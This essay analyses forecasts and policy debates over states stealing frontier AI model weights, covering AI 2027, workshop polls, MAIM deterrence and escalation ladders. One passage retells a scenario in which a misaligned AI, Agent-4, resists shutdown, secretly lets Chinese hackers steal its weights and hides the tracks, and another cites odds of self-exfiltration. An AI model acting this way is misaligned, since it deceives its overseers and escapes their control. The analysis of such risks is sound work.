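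DeepCent starts at security level 0 because Chinese developers were publishing their work. It later passes OpenBrain in security because it fears American sabotage and the Chinese government concentrates the work at one site. Dean thought that moving from level 3 to level 5 would take about 12 months in either country, even with a top-priority government effort and AI that hacks better than people.

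Dean based his estimate of the share of compromised staff on the rate of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project, which he put at about half a percent. The share rises to 1 percent in 2026. The number of compromised staff then falls, because AI takes over most of the research and OpenBrain cuts the number of people with access. Dean's text puts OpenBrain at level 5 for secrets in 2028, but his figures have it there by December 2027.

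When China attacks with the full resources of a state in February 2027, OpenBrain has only level 3 protection, which is designed for a much weaker opponent. If Dean was right about level 3, the theft's success is unsurprising. Dean's security levels for the period after February 2027 assume that the theft pushes the government to help, so they describe what follows a detected theft and are not evidence that one will happen.

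### The workshop polls

Dean based several predictions on anonymous polls at two meetings on AI security. The larger was a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, where 27 of 30 people answered. They could agree with a statement, disagree or stay neutral:

- A state will most likely steal the weights of a leading model from an American company before 2030: 21 agreed, 4 were neutral and 2 disagreed.
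- No AI company will reach SL5 for its weights unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the government helps: 17 agreed, 5 were neutral and 5 disagreed.
- If the government made AI security its first defense priority, with more than $100 billion, a whole AI project could reach SL5 in under six months: 6 agreed, 6 were neutral and 15 disagreed.

These answers are better evidence than the single unnamed expert behind Aschenbrenner's odds, but 27 people is a small sample. Even if they had been a random sample of security specialists, the true share expecting a theft could plausibly be from about 59 to 89 percent. For the statement about SL5 and government help, the range would be about 44 to 78 percent, so the poll is not enough to conclude that most specialists agree with it. The sample was not random, and people who spend a day at an AI security workshop probably worry about theft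 more than most of their colleagues.

The 78 percent is the share of participants who agreed with the statement, not the group's estimate of the chance of theft. Someone who thought theft 55 percent likely could agree, as could someone who was certain. The statement also covered theft by any state of any leading American model up to 2030, while *AI 2027* describes China stealing the leading company's best model by early 2027. A participant could therefore agree with the statement and still think the story's date unlikely.

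Dean reported that a later poll, held in an online session in January 2025, had ten participants and a 90 percent response rate, so perhaps only nine answered. The group gave probabilities, which Dean then compared with the events in the story.

| Question to the January 2025 group | Group's answer | What Dean forecast |
|---|---|---|
| If a state steals leading American weights in 2027, does the US government find out in under a month? | 46.9% | It finds out within four weeks |
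| If the government learns that China stole a strong hacking AI, does it urgently step in to raise security to SL5 within six months? | 32.8% | Reaching SL5 takes about 12 months |
| Does a data center the size of Stargate, the cluster planned for OpenAI, meet SL5 before 2028? | 41.5% | The leading American project gets there around the end of 2027 |
| Do 200 top researchers on a US government project include at least one spy or coerced person, even after screening? | 51.0% | One remains until August 2027 |

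Dean departed from the poll on detection and on the date of SL5 for similar reasons. In the story, AI advances quickly and the government is already closely involved, so it would notice sooner and act faster than the group's general estimate implied. That is fair, because the group was not asked to imagine those conditions. With so few answers, the gap between 47 and 50 percent means little. If one of ten people changed an answer from 20 to 80 percent, the average would move by six points.

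However, both changes make it easier for the United States to protect its next model. Detection matters most, because if OpenBrain did not notice the theft of Agent-2, the White House would have no reason to send military staff, OpenBrain would have less reason to close its connections, and China could come back for Agent-3. The single theft therefore depends on early detection. In the story, the government learns of the theft almost at once, but the people Dean consulted thought it slightly more likely than not that the government would fail to learn of a theft within a month.

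### One theft or several

After AI 2027 came out, a reader in an online discussion called it naive to think that China could steal weights only once or twice. The reader described an attacker with plenty of money and insiders who already knew the company's systems, and asked whether the scenario took distillation into account.

Dean, who posts there as romeo, agreed that China could very plausibly steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well. He called the choice a "toss up" and recalled two considerations that had decided it. OpenBrain and the government could make another theft much harder and slower, quickly and at little cost. China was also only two or three months behind throughout 2027, so another theft would gain it too little to justify the extra expense.

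The claim that China had little to gain fits badly with the rest of the story. In October, many people at OpenBrain and in the government think they can't risk a pause because the American lead is only two months. If two months matters that much, closing the gap should be worth a great deal to China, especially with AI advancing so fast by then. The Chinese leaders in the story seem to see this, since their doves propose another attempt in August.

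Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research who had commented on the scenario before its release, doubted that security would improve enough. He guessed that China would steal again and would probably get the full weights of Agent-3 or Agent-4. If it did not, he thought it would at least use distillation to copy what one of them had gained from reinforcement learning. He said Dean's forecast ignored distillation. He thought a single theft was plausible but less likely.

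Greenblatt had become less optimistic about limits on uploads, because developers were training smaller models with more reinforcement learning and it looked easier to compress models before moving them. Dean's figures partly support this worry. In them, the leading model's weights shrink from ten terabytes in April 2027 to five in December, which halves the time a thief needs to move them at a given speed.

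Greenblatt also suggested that a second theft might not happen because, when AI improves this fast, China has time for only a few operations that each take months. He counted three main models before OpenBrain reaches strong security at the end of 2027, so two thefts would mean losing most of them. He found Dean's date for that security vaguely plausible, assuming AI does much of the security work.

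A thief's chances also depend on how well the owner can learn from the first theft. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he described as hastily written, Banerjee thought an attacker might get only one chance, since the labs would then tighten security. But he would not be surprised if attackers got many, because security is hard. He also thought an unreleased model that speeds up AI research was one of the few worth stealing. OpenBrain keeps producing such models after Agent-2, so China still has a reason to steal after February.

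On balance, the case for at least one more attempt is stronger than the case for a single theft. Dean's point about security explains why another attempt might fail, and Greenblatt's point about time explains why China might manage only one theft, but neither is a reason for China to stop trying. The single-theft story requires a company that detects the theft at once, a government that acts on it within weeks, and a Chinese leadership that accepts falling two months behind while it plans for a possible war over Taiwan.

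Dean was also unsure about *AI 2027*'s assumption that American and Chinese efforts to sabotage each other's projects would roughly cancel out. If attackers had the advantage, he thought, sabotage could slow both countries a great deal and change the story. He connected this with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. His published forecast is less balanced than his comment suggests. By December 2027, ten months after American retaliation fails in the scenario, the forecast has American attacks cutting DeepCent's progress multiplier by 40 percent and Chinese attacks cutting OpenBrain's by only 5 percent.

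### The same theft in later work

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, includes the second theft that Kokotajlo and colleagues left out of *AI 2027*. The two main changes from *AI 2027* are that OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it, and that Agent-4 resists when OpenBrain tries to shut it down. The American government is also somewhat more competent, among other smaller changes, but the early theft stays. In early 2027, when DeepCent is more than six months behind, China has spies in all three American companies and steals Agent-2 in an operation that is far from subtle. DeepCent trains the model further and renames it Deep-1. The White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to the security teams of all three companies.

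In the second theft the insider is an AI model, Agent-4, which security clearances could not have caught. By September 2027 Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover that it is misaligned. It could copy its own weights out of the company's computers, which researchers call self-exfiltration, but it would then have little computing power, no powerful allies and no innocent explanation if anyone caught it. Chinese attempts to steal weights are common and Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it lets the next attempt succeed and covers the tracks. In early October DeepCent gets a full copy of Agent-4. No one at OpenBrain notices, and the Chinese hackers do not know that they had help.

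Deep-1, which is also misaligned, starts working with the stolen model. Later that month the President orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4, without knowing that China already has it. In November China takes the lead for the first time. The cautious decision that *AI 2027* presents as the better choice loses the United States its lead here, partly because of a theft the country never detected.

Dean's forecast includes self-exfiltration, with a 4 percent chance that OpenBrain's best model copies itself out of the data center in August 2027 and a 30 percent chance in December. Those figures cover only an AI that escapes by its own efforts. An AI that helps a state steal it also has the state's resources, so the combined risk should be higher than the risk of escape or state theft alone. This is a gap in the one-theft story, which relies on OpenBrain's security improving while Agent-4 takes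 charge of it.

The later scenario shows how much depends on whether anyone detects the theft of Agent-2. It comes from the same group as *AI 2027* and keeps most of its assumptions, so it is not evidence that the theft is likely. The group deliberately changed few things so that readers could see the effect of each change.

The AI Futures Project's exercises also begin after the theft. Its *About Us* page describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people, which the group has run more than 30 times with participants including AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The game starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outdoes the best human programmers and China has stolen its weights. In *AI 2027*, China has only the previous model at that point, so the players face an even closer race.

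The project chose April 2027 because it considered that the last point in the scenario that was anywhere close to a robust prediction. It also thought no AI company was likely to become secure enough in the near future to stop China from stealing its weights. Kokotajlo and colleagues were more cautious in the scenario itself, where they wrote that their forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. The theft comes two months into 2027. Every game starts with China already holding the weights, so the exercises can test how governments and companies might react to a theft but not whether one would happen. Players often reach superintelligence, cyberattacks happen in every game, and a few games have ended in a third world war.

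The date of the theft has probably slipped. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He also noted that AI would reach that point in 2028 if events continued at about 65 percent of the scenario's speed. At that speed, the theft, which the scenario places 22 months after its publication, would happen in early 2028. The delay does not by itself weaken the story's logic, since China's leaders act when a model is good enough to be worth their one chance. But it gives OpenBrain's real counterparts about another year to improve their security before anyone has a model like Agent-2.

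## Superintelligence Strategy and theft as a step in mutual sabotage

Aschenbrenner wanted to keep everyone, China above all, from stealing models, and thought only a government project could do it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) set a lower goal, which was to keep models from terrorists and from employees who might leak them on principle. It called security that could stop a superpower "implausible". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accepted that superpowers can steal each other's models, and hoped that each side's ability to sabotage the other would keep either from trying to dominate.

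### Why a state would sabotage a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues began with what a country could do if it alone had superintelligence. With "subnuclear dominance", it could overpower most opponents but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that threat too. The country's AI might locate every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or design defenses that stopped whatever missiles survived a first strike. They compared a country with such a monopoly to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

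A country that lost control of a superintelligence would endanger everyone, and one that kept control could subjugate everyone else. Either outcome threatens the survival of rival states, so Hendrycks and colleagues expected those states to disable a country's project to build one before it succeeded. They called this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

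MAIM has only a limited resemblance to MAD, which rests on retaliation for an attack. Under MAIM, a state attacks an AI project because of what the project might produce. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compared this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They wanted MAIM to hold back dangerous projects for some years, until states could move to an arrangement they could verify.

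*Superintelligence Strategy* was most concerned with deterring an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs does AI research without people. Other writers call this an intelligence explosion. The paper distinguished it from research in which AI assists human scientists, and argued that a country that started one could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage.

Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) the default, whether or not anyone adopted it as a policy, because they thought states already had the means and motive for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja listed the weak points of the leading AI projects. The projects needed data centers worth billions of dollars, which gave off too much heat to hide easily underground. A powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Most labs had such lax security that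 well-resourced states could get at their information, and a company that tried to fix all this quickly would fall behind its competitors.

These weaknesses show that a state could sabotage a rival, but not that it would. Hendrycks and colleagues cited two preventive attacks that people seriously considered. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s considered crippling China's nuclear program. Neither attack happened, and both countries built large arsenals. North Korea later built nuclear weapons too. Iran is a better precedent for MAIM, but it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do.

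### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder ranks hostile acts by severity, so that each side can tell how far the other has gone and back down before the next step. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted the AI powers to work out such a ladder in advance, as the nuclear powers had, so that neither would mistake a limited attack on a data center for the start of a war. Their example ladder has five rungs.

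| Rung, from the bottom | What a state does | Effect on the rival's project |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Collects details of the project in secret | None directly |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders to tamper with training data or weights, or hackers to degrade a training run; steals the model's weights | Delay or a worse model from tampering; none from theft alone |
| Overt cyberattack | Disables a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant | A visible interruption |
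| Physical attack | Strikes data centers with missiles or other weapons | Loss of chips and buildings |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | Pressure on the government behind the project |

Hendrycks and colleagues thought physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, since quieter methods might be enough. They thought a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would let a state spy on most AI companies. Training runs often produce disappointing results for ordinary reasons, so a company might not realize that someone had interfered with one.

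Some of the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* is meant to keep a conflict from escalating. The paper recommends that states develop better cyberweapons against AI projects, so that no one would need missiles, and build data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. It also recommends inspections that would let governments tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one.

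### Keeping weights from terrorists

In Aschenbrenner's essay, protecting weights is part of winning the race with China. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as part of nonproliferation, along with tracking AI chips and making AI services refuse dangerous requests. They expected the threat of sabotage to restrain superpowers, but terrorists have no AI projects to sabotage, so states have to keep the technology out of their hands. The United States and China share an interest in doing so.

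Hendrycks and colleagues thought that publishing the weights of a dangerous model might be worse than losing them to a rival superpower. A Chinese agency with a stolen model would have its own reasons to keep it from terrorists. If someone published the weights, anyone could use them to help design a pathogen or attack a power grid, and no government could recall them.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also considers ideological insiders, employees who might release a model because they believe everyone should have it. They need no foreign sponsor and may already have access. The paper calls problems with clear solutions "tame" and problems that change as people try to solve them "wicked". It classes patching known flaws in a developer's computers as tame, and ideological leaks, other insider threats and the balance between security and productivity as wicked.

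They gave three reasons against trying to stop a superpower:

- **Time.** The work would take years.
- **People.** A lab that wanted to shut out Chinese intelligence would lose many of its Chinese and other foreign researchers.
- **Sabotage.** A project that rivals could not penetrate would be more likely to provoke an attack.

Aschenbrenner agreed that the work would take years and concluded that it should start at once. The essays differ because Aschenbrenner thought American security depended on a long lead, while Hendrycks and colleagues thought a long lead might provoke an attack. They objected to a Manhattan Project for AI for the same reason, arguing that no one could hide it and that rivals would respond with hostile measures.

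Losing foreign researchers does real harm, and *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends easier immigration for AI scientists as part of its plan for economic strength. But this is a reason to avoid screening staff by nationality more than a reason to avoid strong security in general. A company could limit how many people have access to the weights, or require two people to approve each use, regardless of nationality. Screening by nationality would also miss people like the last spy in *AI 2027*, who is not a Chinese national.

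The claim about sabotage is harder to judge, because better security would have two opposite effects. A government that could no longer see into a rival's project might fear it more, and without covert methods it would have only cruder ones left. But it might also be afraid to use those. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leadership that had lost its covert options might decide that a missile strike on an American data center was too dangerous. Strong security could therefore make sabotage less likely overall but more violent when it happened.

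The preference for publishing less and tolerating theft by superpowers also has a gap, because it assumes that the thief guards the stolen copy. Theft by a superpower may be better than publication, but it makes a leak to terrorists more likely. If the owner and the thief each had an independent 5 percent chance per year of losing the weights to a terrorist group, the chance that at least one would lose them would be nearly 10 percent. Dean put the leading Chinese company at security level 0 in 2024, and a state could also sell or give a stolen model to an ally.

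### Does theft belong on a ladder of sabotage?

Of the acts on the ladder above ordinary spying, only theft leaves the victim's project intact. The owner still has the weights, its data centers still run, and its next model arrives on schedule. It loses only its advantage over the attacker, who now has the model too.

A defender of "Superintelligence Strategy", commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, called stealing weights "arguably a type of maiming attack". The commenter reasoned that a state's security depends on the gap between its AI and its rival's, and that stealing the rival's weights reduces this gap as surely as wrecking its training run would.

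Stealing a rival's model addresses only one of the two dangers that MAIM is supposed to prevent. If China fears American domination, having an equal model removes much of that fear. If it fears that the Americans will lose control of their AI, a copy does not help, because the original is still running and a second country is now running the same model. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, China ends up with Agent-4, a model that its makers were about to shut down as untrustworthy. A state that thought a rival's model was dangerous in itself would have to disable it.

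Theft also doesn't slow anyone down. Hendrycks and Khoja wanted to delay superintelligence for some years, and each month that sabotage sets back a leading project adds to that delay. A theft instead gives the trailing country a better research assistant, which speeds up the race as a whole.

Theft could still discourage a bid for dominance by making it less rewarding. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that easily stolen weights make winning the race less valuable and losing it less bad. A simple calculation shows how much. Suppose a country values being the only one with AGI at *W*, values being the only one without it at *L*, and values a world where both have it at *E*. If the loser of the race manages to steal the winner's model with probability *s*, then:

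- winning is worth (1 − *s*)*W* + *sE*
- losing is worth (1 − *s*)*L* + *sE*
- the difference, which is the reason to race, is (1 − *s*)(*W* − *L*)

If theft succeeds four times in five, the incentive to race is a fifth of what it would be with perfect security. This calculation assumes that both countries are equally good at stealing and that a copy is worth as much to the thief as to the owner. The second assumption is doubtful if the thief is short of chips.

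In *AI 2027*, theft instead makes OpenBrain more determined to race. China steals Agent-2, and OpenBrain then secures its later models, so China is close behind while winning is worth as much as before. A single theft followed by better security is probably the worst combination for anyone who wants both sides to slow down. The forum post's argument holds only if the leader expects every model it builds to be stolen.

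Steps on an escalation ladder also have to send the rival a message. Hendrycks and Khoja argued that a country can use an early, limited attack to tell a rival that it has crossed a line, even when other communication has failed. An unnoticed theft can't do this, and thieves usually want to go unnoticed. Secret tampering with a training run also sends no message, but it at least delays the project. Even a detected theft is ambiguous, since it could be a warning or simply an attempt to catch up.

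Theft could also be the first step in the thief's own bid for dominance. Some of the specialists Harris and Harris interviewed expected China to steal a model and then sabotage the lab that made it. Both acts appear on the ladder, but together they would leave China ahead, whereas MAIM is meant to keep any state from gaining dominance. An American government that detected a theft would therefore have to consider whether sabotage would follow.

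Theft's place on the ladder is about right if the rungs measure how provocative an act is, because taking a company's most valuable file is more hostile than reading its messages and less alarming than openly attacking a power plant. But it would be clearer to say that states can respond to a rival's lead either by catching up or by holding the rival back, and that theft is a way of catching up.

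### When stealing replaces sabotage

A trailing state that can always steal the leading model may not need to sabotage anyone. Wildeford and Delaney cited the possibility of such theft as one reason to doubt that superintelligence would lead to world domination. They thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and could use stolen models to stay competitive even if its own industry fell behind. They added that China was only about six months behind, and that a nuclear power could probably protect its arsenal well enough to keep deterring attack.

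Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the point about the six-month gap by arguing that, in an intelligence recursion, a few months could be enough for the leader to reach superintelligence and leave its rivals far behind. This does not fully answer the point about theft, because if China could copy the leader's latest model during the recursion, it could start its own. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to protect its weights from a superpower, which Hendrycks and colleagues considered implausible.

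Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, worked this into an estimate. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, used the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and broke the prediction into three claims:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
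| If so, China attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplied together, these give about 25 percent. Delaney listed theft among the reasons to doubt that China would attack. If China could still steal weights deep into an intelligence explosion, the US might never gain a large lead, and China might trust that it could follow closely. Delaney also gave the usual counterargument, that China has fewer chips and might not keep up even with the same models.

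The estimate depends on how easy theft is. For example, if reliable theft cut the chance of a Chinese attack from 60 to 30 percent, the total would fall to about 13 percent. Theft would also not count as an attack under Delaney's definition, because it delays no one. Delaney's list of attacks runs from cyberattacks on data centers through the killing of researchers and missile strikes to nuclear explosions high above the United States, and does not include copying a model.

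The two parts of *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore conflict. Poor security makes sabotage easy, which supports MAIM, but it also makes theft easy, which gives states less reason to use sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja came close to this point when they wrote that Russia, whose own AI industry is weak, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. On that view, a country that cannot build such models has less reason to start a war if it can steal them.

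That may be a better defense of weak security than the one based on sabotage, but it requires the leading country to accept regularly losing its best models. Few governments would choose this openly. Delaney noted that someone who wanted MAIM to work would advise against SL5, since weaker security lets rivals see into a project and disable it with cyberattacks instead of missiles. The paper's defender made a similar recommendation, and said that making projects harder to spy on or steal from was one of the changes that would weaken deterrence.

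### Letting rivals look in while keeping terrorists out

MAIM requires each superpower to know what its rivals are building, and nonproliferation requires the same projects to be secure against theft by terrorists. RAND's security levels suggest how both might be possible. A developer at SL3 or SL4 could stop criminal gangs and most insiders, but a top-priority operation by a leading state would still succeed. Monitoring a project also takes much less access than stealing its weights. An intelligence agency might need only messages, power bills and an employee who talks to learn whether a company has started an intelligence recursion, so rivals could learn roughly how far the company had got even if it guarded its weights closely.

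In practice the two are harder to separate. Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights stops both an employee who wants to publish them and one who works for Beijing. A flaw that lets an intelligence service into a company's internal chat also lets in any criminal who finds it. A government that knew of such a flaw and left it open so that a rival could watch would risk someone else finding it.

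AI is also likely to narrow the gap in hacking ability between terrorists and states. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that capable AI hackers would lower the barriers for rogue actors. If a small group with a good model could attack like a state agency, security that stopped terrorists would also stop many state operations. The range of security levels on RAND's scale that stop terrorists but not states would then shrink as models improved, just when MAIM depended on it most.

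Hendrycks and colleagues hoped inspections would eventually replace some spying. A government that could openly inspect a rival's data centers would not need to hack the staff of the rival's AI companies, and those companies could then protect their model weights as well as they liked. This would be the best solution, but it requires countries that are planning to sabotage each other to reach an agreement.

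### Whether spies could see enough

The critics who wrote most about observation doubted that spying would give governments the information they needed. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of *Superintelligence Strategy*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) feared that bad intelligence would lead a state to attack too early. They warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror," in which each side would watch the other with near paranoia because no one would know when a rival had reached the critical point.

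Arnold, who had proposed the tiers of security for AI models, made a similar case in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He argued that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledged, and that a sudden jump in AI ability could surprise a rival.

Wildeford and Delaney compared mutual sabotage with nuclear war. A missile launch is unmistakable, and the other side can detect it in time to respond. AI improves gradually, so a leader could move toward superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Companies might also spread their training across many sites or move it underground. Even if nothing were hidden, a foreign government might not be able to judge what the AI could do.

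*AI 2027* shows why it is hard to tell when a recursion has begun. OpenBrain's progress multiplier climbs from 1.5 to 25 in about a year and a half. People still take part in the research for most of that time, so the process does not meet Hendrycks and Khoja's definition of a recursion. By the time it clearly does, OpenBrain is doing two years of algorithmic research every month.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, pointed out that developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be. A model's abilities can also grow after training as people find better ways to use it. Even a spy who read every file in the company would therefore be unable to reliably predict what its models will be able to do.

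The critics did not discuss how a state with stolen weights can test the model itself instead of relying on intercepted reports. This makes theft the most informative kind of espionage, so even a state that only wants to monitor its rival has a motive to steal. The rival could not tell such a theft from an attempt to catch up.

Abecassis also called the plan for inspections circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expected the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. But a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it cannot detect, and it would need the inspections to detect that activity. He thought a state could escape this circle only by threatening targets with no clear link to dangerous AI, which would be a much more aggressive policy.

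Hendrycks and Khoja replied to most of these points in September 2025:

- **Poor visibility.** They agreed that it made conflict more likely, but said this was true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM.
- **Speed.** Most projections had a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.
- **Vague red lines.** Deterrence can work without precise ones. No rival had taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States had never said exactly what would trigger a response. They accepted that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work.
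- **Inspections.** States would not accept verification without a strong reason, and mutual vulnerability could supply one.

The reply on speed is reasonable, though it depends on forecasts that range widely. The power grid example is less convincing. Everyone can tell when the lights go out, so the only doubt is how the United States would respond. With AI, the rival would also be unsure whether the event had happened. Hendrycks and Khoja were right that a race would be dangerous without MAIM, but a policy of attacking on uncertain evidence could make it more dangerous. Their case rests on a comparison with an opaque and heavily guarded race, which they thought would lead to panic. Neither side has evidence on which would be worse.

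### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threat would deter anyone. A state that gave up its AI project to avoid sabotage would lose about as much as if the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money protecting its project and might choose less risky methods, and its refusal to negotiate would show others what it intended.

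Abecassis thought sabotage would usually only delay AI development. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one from before an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two strategy exercises he knew of, one based on *AI 2027*, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly. He had not seen a game in which sabotage, or even missile strikes, stopped AI development. Games are weak evidence of how governments would act, but these results match Dean's assumption that the two sides' sabotage would roughly cancel out.

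If sabotage only delays a project, theft becomes more attractive by comparison. A state might spend a great deal on sabotage that delays its rival by three months, when a successful theft could advance its own project by six. It could also do both, and use the delay to get the stolen model running.

### Resilience in place of sabotage

Later work by the RAND critics sought stability through protection. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argued that superintelligence would arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no country would have a single moment to seize control. He proposed a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep developing their own AI, learn as much as possible about each other's progress, and make their societies and data centers harder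 to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also wanted to make the American AI industry more resilient, and modeled their strategy on developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry.

Mazarr thought MAIM was based on the wrong lesson from the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to survive an attack and retaliate. The superpowers, he argued, had learned to avoid being permanently ready to strike first. This is a fair criticism of the analogy, though Hendrycks and Khoja said they used the comparison mainly for teaching and based their case on features of AI itself.

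His own plan has a problem with espionage too. Under it, the United States would learn everything it can about Chinese AI while hiding, dispersing and protecting its own. If China did the same, each side would know less about the other, and the reassurance he wanted would be harder to give. His answer depends on his forecast of gradual progress, in which a country can safely be somewhat wrong about its rival. If AI research speeds up as quickly as in *AI 2027*, that ignorance could be dangerous.

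MIRI proposed moving the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Governments can watch factories and buildings from outside, so they would need neither spies in the labs nor copies of the models, and companies could protect their weights against everyone. But countries would have to stop developing the most advanced AI for some time and forgo its benefits, which Hendrycks and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

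## Scenarios and essays in which no state steals a model

Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Hendrycks disagree about whether anyone can stop a rival state from taking the leading model, but they all expect a rival to want it. Other accounts of advanced AI reach their conclusions without a theft. Some writers considered theft and thought it would change little. Others describe dangers that would exist whichever country led, so stealing a model to gain the lead would not be worthwhile.

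Few of these works ignore the theft of models completely. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Its main text never mentions theft or espionage, and rivalry between states appears only as a reason for governments to adopt AI quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society much as electricity and the internet did. They mention the theft of weights once, in a list of shocks that a society should be able to absorb.

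*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. A state steals the leading model in one, tries and fails in another, and never tries in the other three.

| Scenario | What happens to the weights | What drives events |
|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | A company publishes them | Progress stalls, or criminals misuse open models |
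| Big AI | American companies keep them | American control of chips, user data and software platforms |
| Diplomacy | A model copies itself out in 2027; a state fails to steal one in 2032 | A scare that pushes governments to cooperate |
| Arms Race | China steals them in 2027 | Military rivalry between the United States and China |
| Take-off | American and Chinese companies publish some of theirs | AI that automates AI research |

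### The same authors with and without a theft

*Arms Race* has a plot similar to that of *AI 2027*. In 2026 FrontierAI, the leading American company, shows the National Security Council a model that has independently found unknown flaws in widely used software. The President starts a secret project with the three leading labs, in government data centers isolated from outside networks. China discovers the project, pools its companies' computing power and decides to break into FrontierAI's servers. It waits for a better model because it expects to get only one chance. In early 2027, when the isolated data centers are almost ready, it steals the weights of several recent models with the help of an insider who has worked at FrontierAI for two years.

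American officials notice quickly but keep quiet in public. China catches up by June 2027, though it struggles to run the models efficiently on its own chips. It keeps them out of its military operations because it fears that someone has poisoned their training data, and instead uses them to speed up the training of its own models. By mid-2028 it is somewhat behind again, because it has weaker infrastructure and lacks unwritten practical know-how. The story ends in either a war or a nuclear standoff over Taiwan.

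The five scenarios share their authors, most of their fictional companies and a starting point in mid-2025. In the four without a successful theft of weights, Özcan and colleagues include some reason why the great powers do not go all out for the leading model:

- **The Plateau:** officials decide that AI will not give anyone a decisive military edge.
- **Big AI:** both governments think AI agents matter a great deal for the economy but cannot yet decide a war.
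- **Take-off:** Chinese leaders expect to gain influence through industry more than through having the best model.
- **Diplomacy:** both countries see the military value of AI, but bureaucracy and poor communication prevent either from organizing a proper program.

These reasons better explain why there is no military-grade operation than why there is no theft at all. A company or a ministry can also want a model to make money. In 2026, American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying commercial products through distillation, and the agents in Big AI would be at least as tempting.

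### Models that spread without spies

Narayanan and Kapoor gave theft little space because they expect capable models to spread whatever anyone does to prevent it. The knowledge needed to build them is already widespread, and many organizations publish their complete code, data and training methods. Training is not expensive enough to stop a state from building such a model, and better algorithms and hardware keep making it cheaper.

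They used these points to argue against nonproliferation, which covers policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licenses to build models, bans on publishing weights and controls on chip exports. They wanted governments to invest instead in resilience, so that society could keep working after a shock. They thought that stealing a strong model and publishing one have similar effects, since either suddenly gives more people an ability that few had before. Email filters, patched software and checks on orders of dangerous materials work the same way in both cases. A country that relied on keeping models in a few hands would be vulnerable after the first leak.

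RAND's figures give the argument some support. Its largest budget for a single state operation is about five times its figure for training Google's Gemini Ultra. By these figures, a state that knew how to train such a model would spend less on training one than on an operation of that size to steal one. But the comparison leaves out research, failed attempts and the difficulty of buying chips, and newer models cost more to train.

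In a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor estimated how long restrictions could delay the spread of a model. They wrote that adversaries, and states in particular, can match the best models "within months", and that the gap between the leading models and those anyone can use is a few months at most. Nuclear nonproliferation had an advantage because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas AI has no such physical bottleneck. They concluded that governments should use the few months that restrictions might provide to strengthen their defenses.

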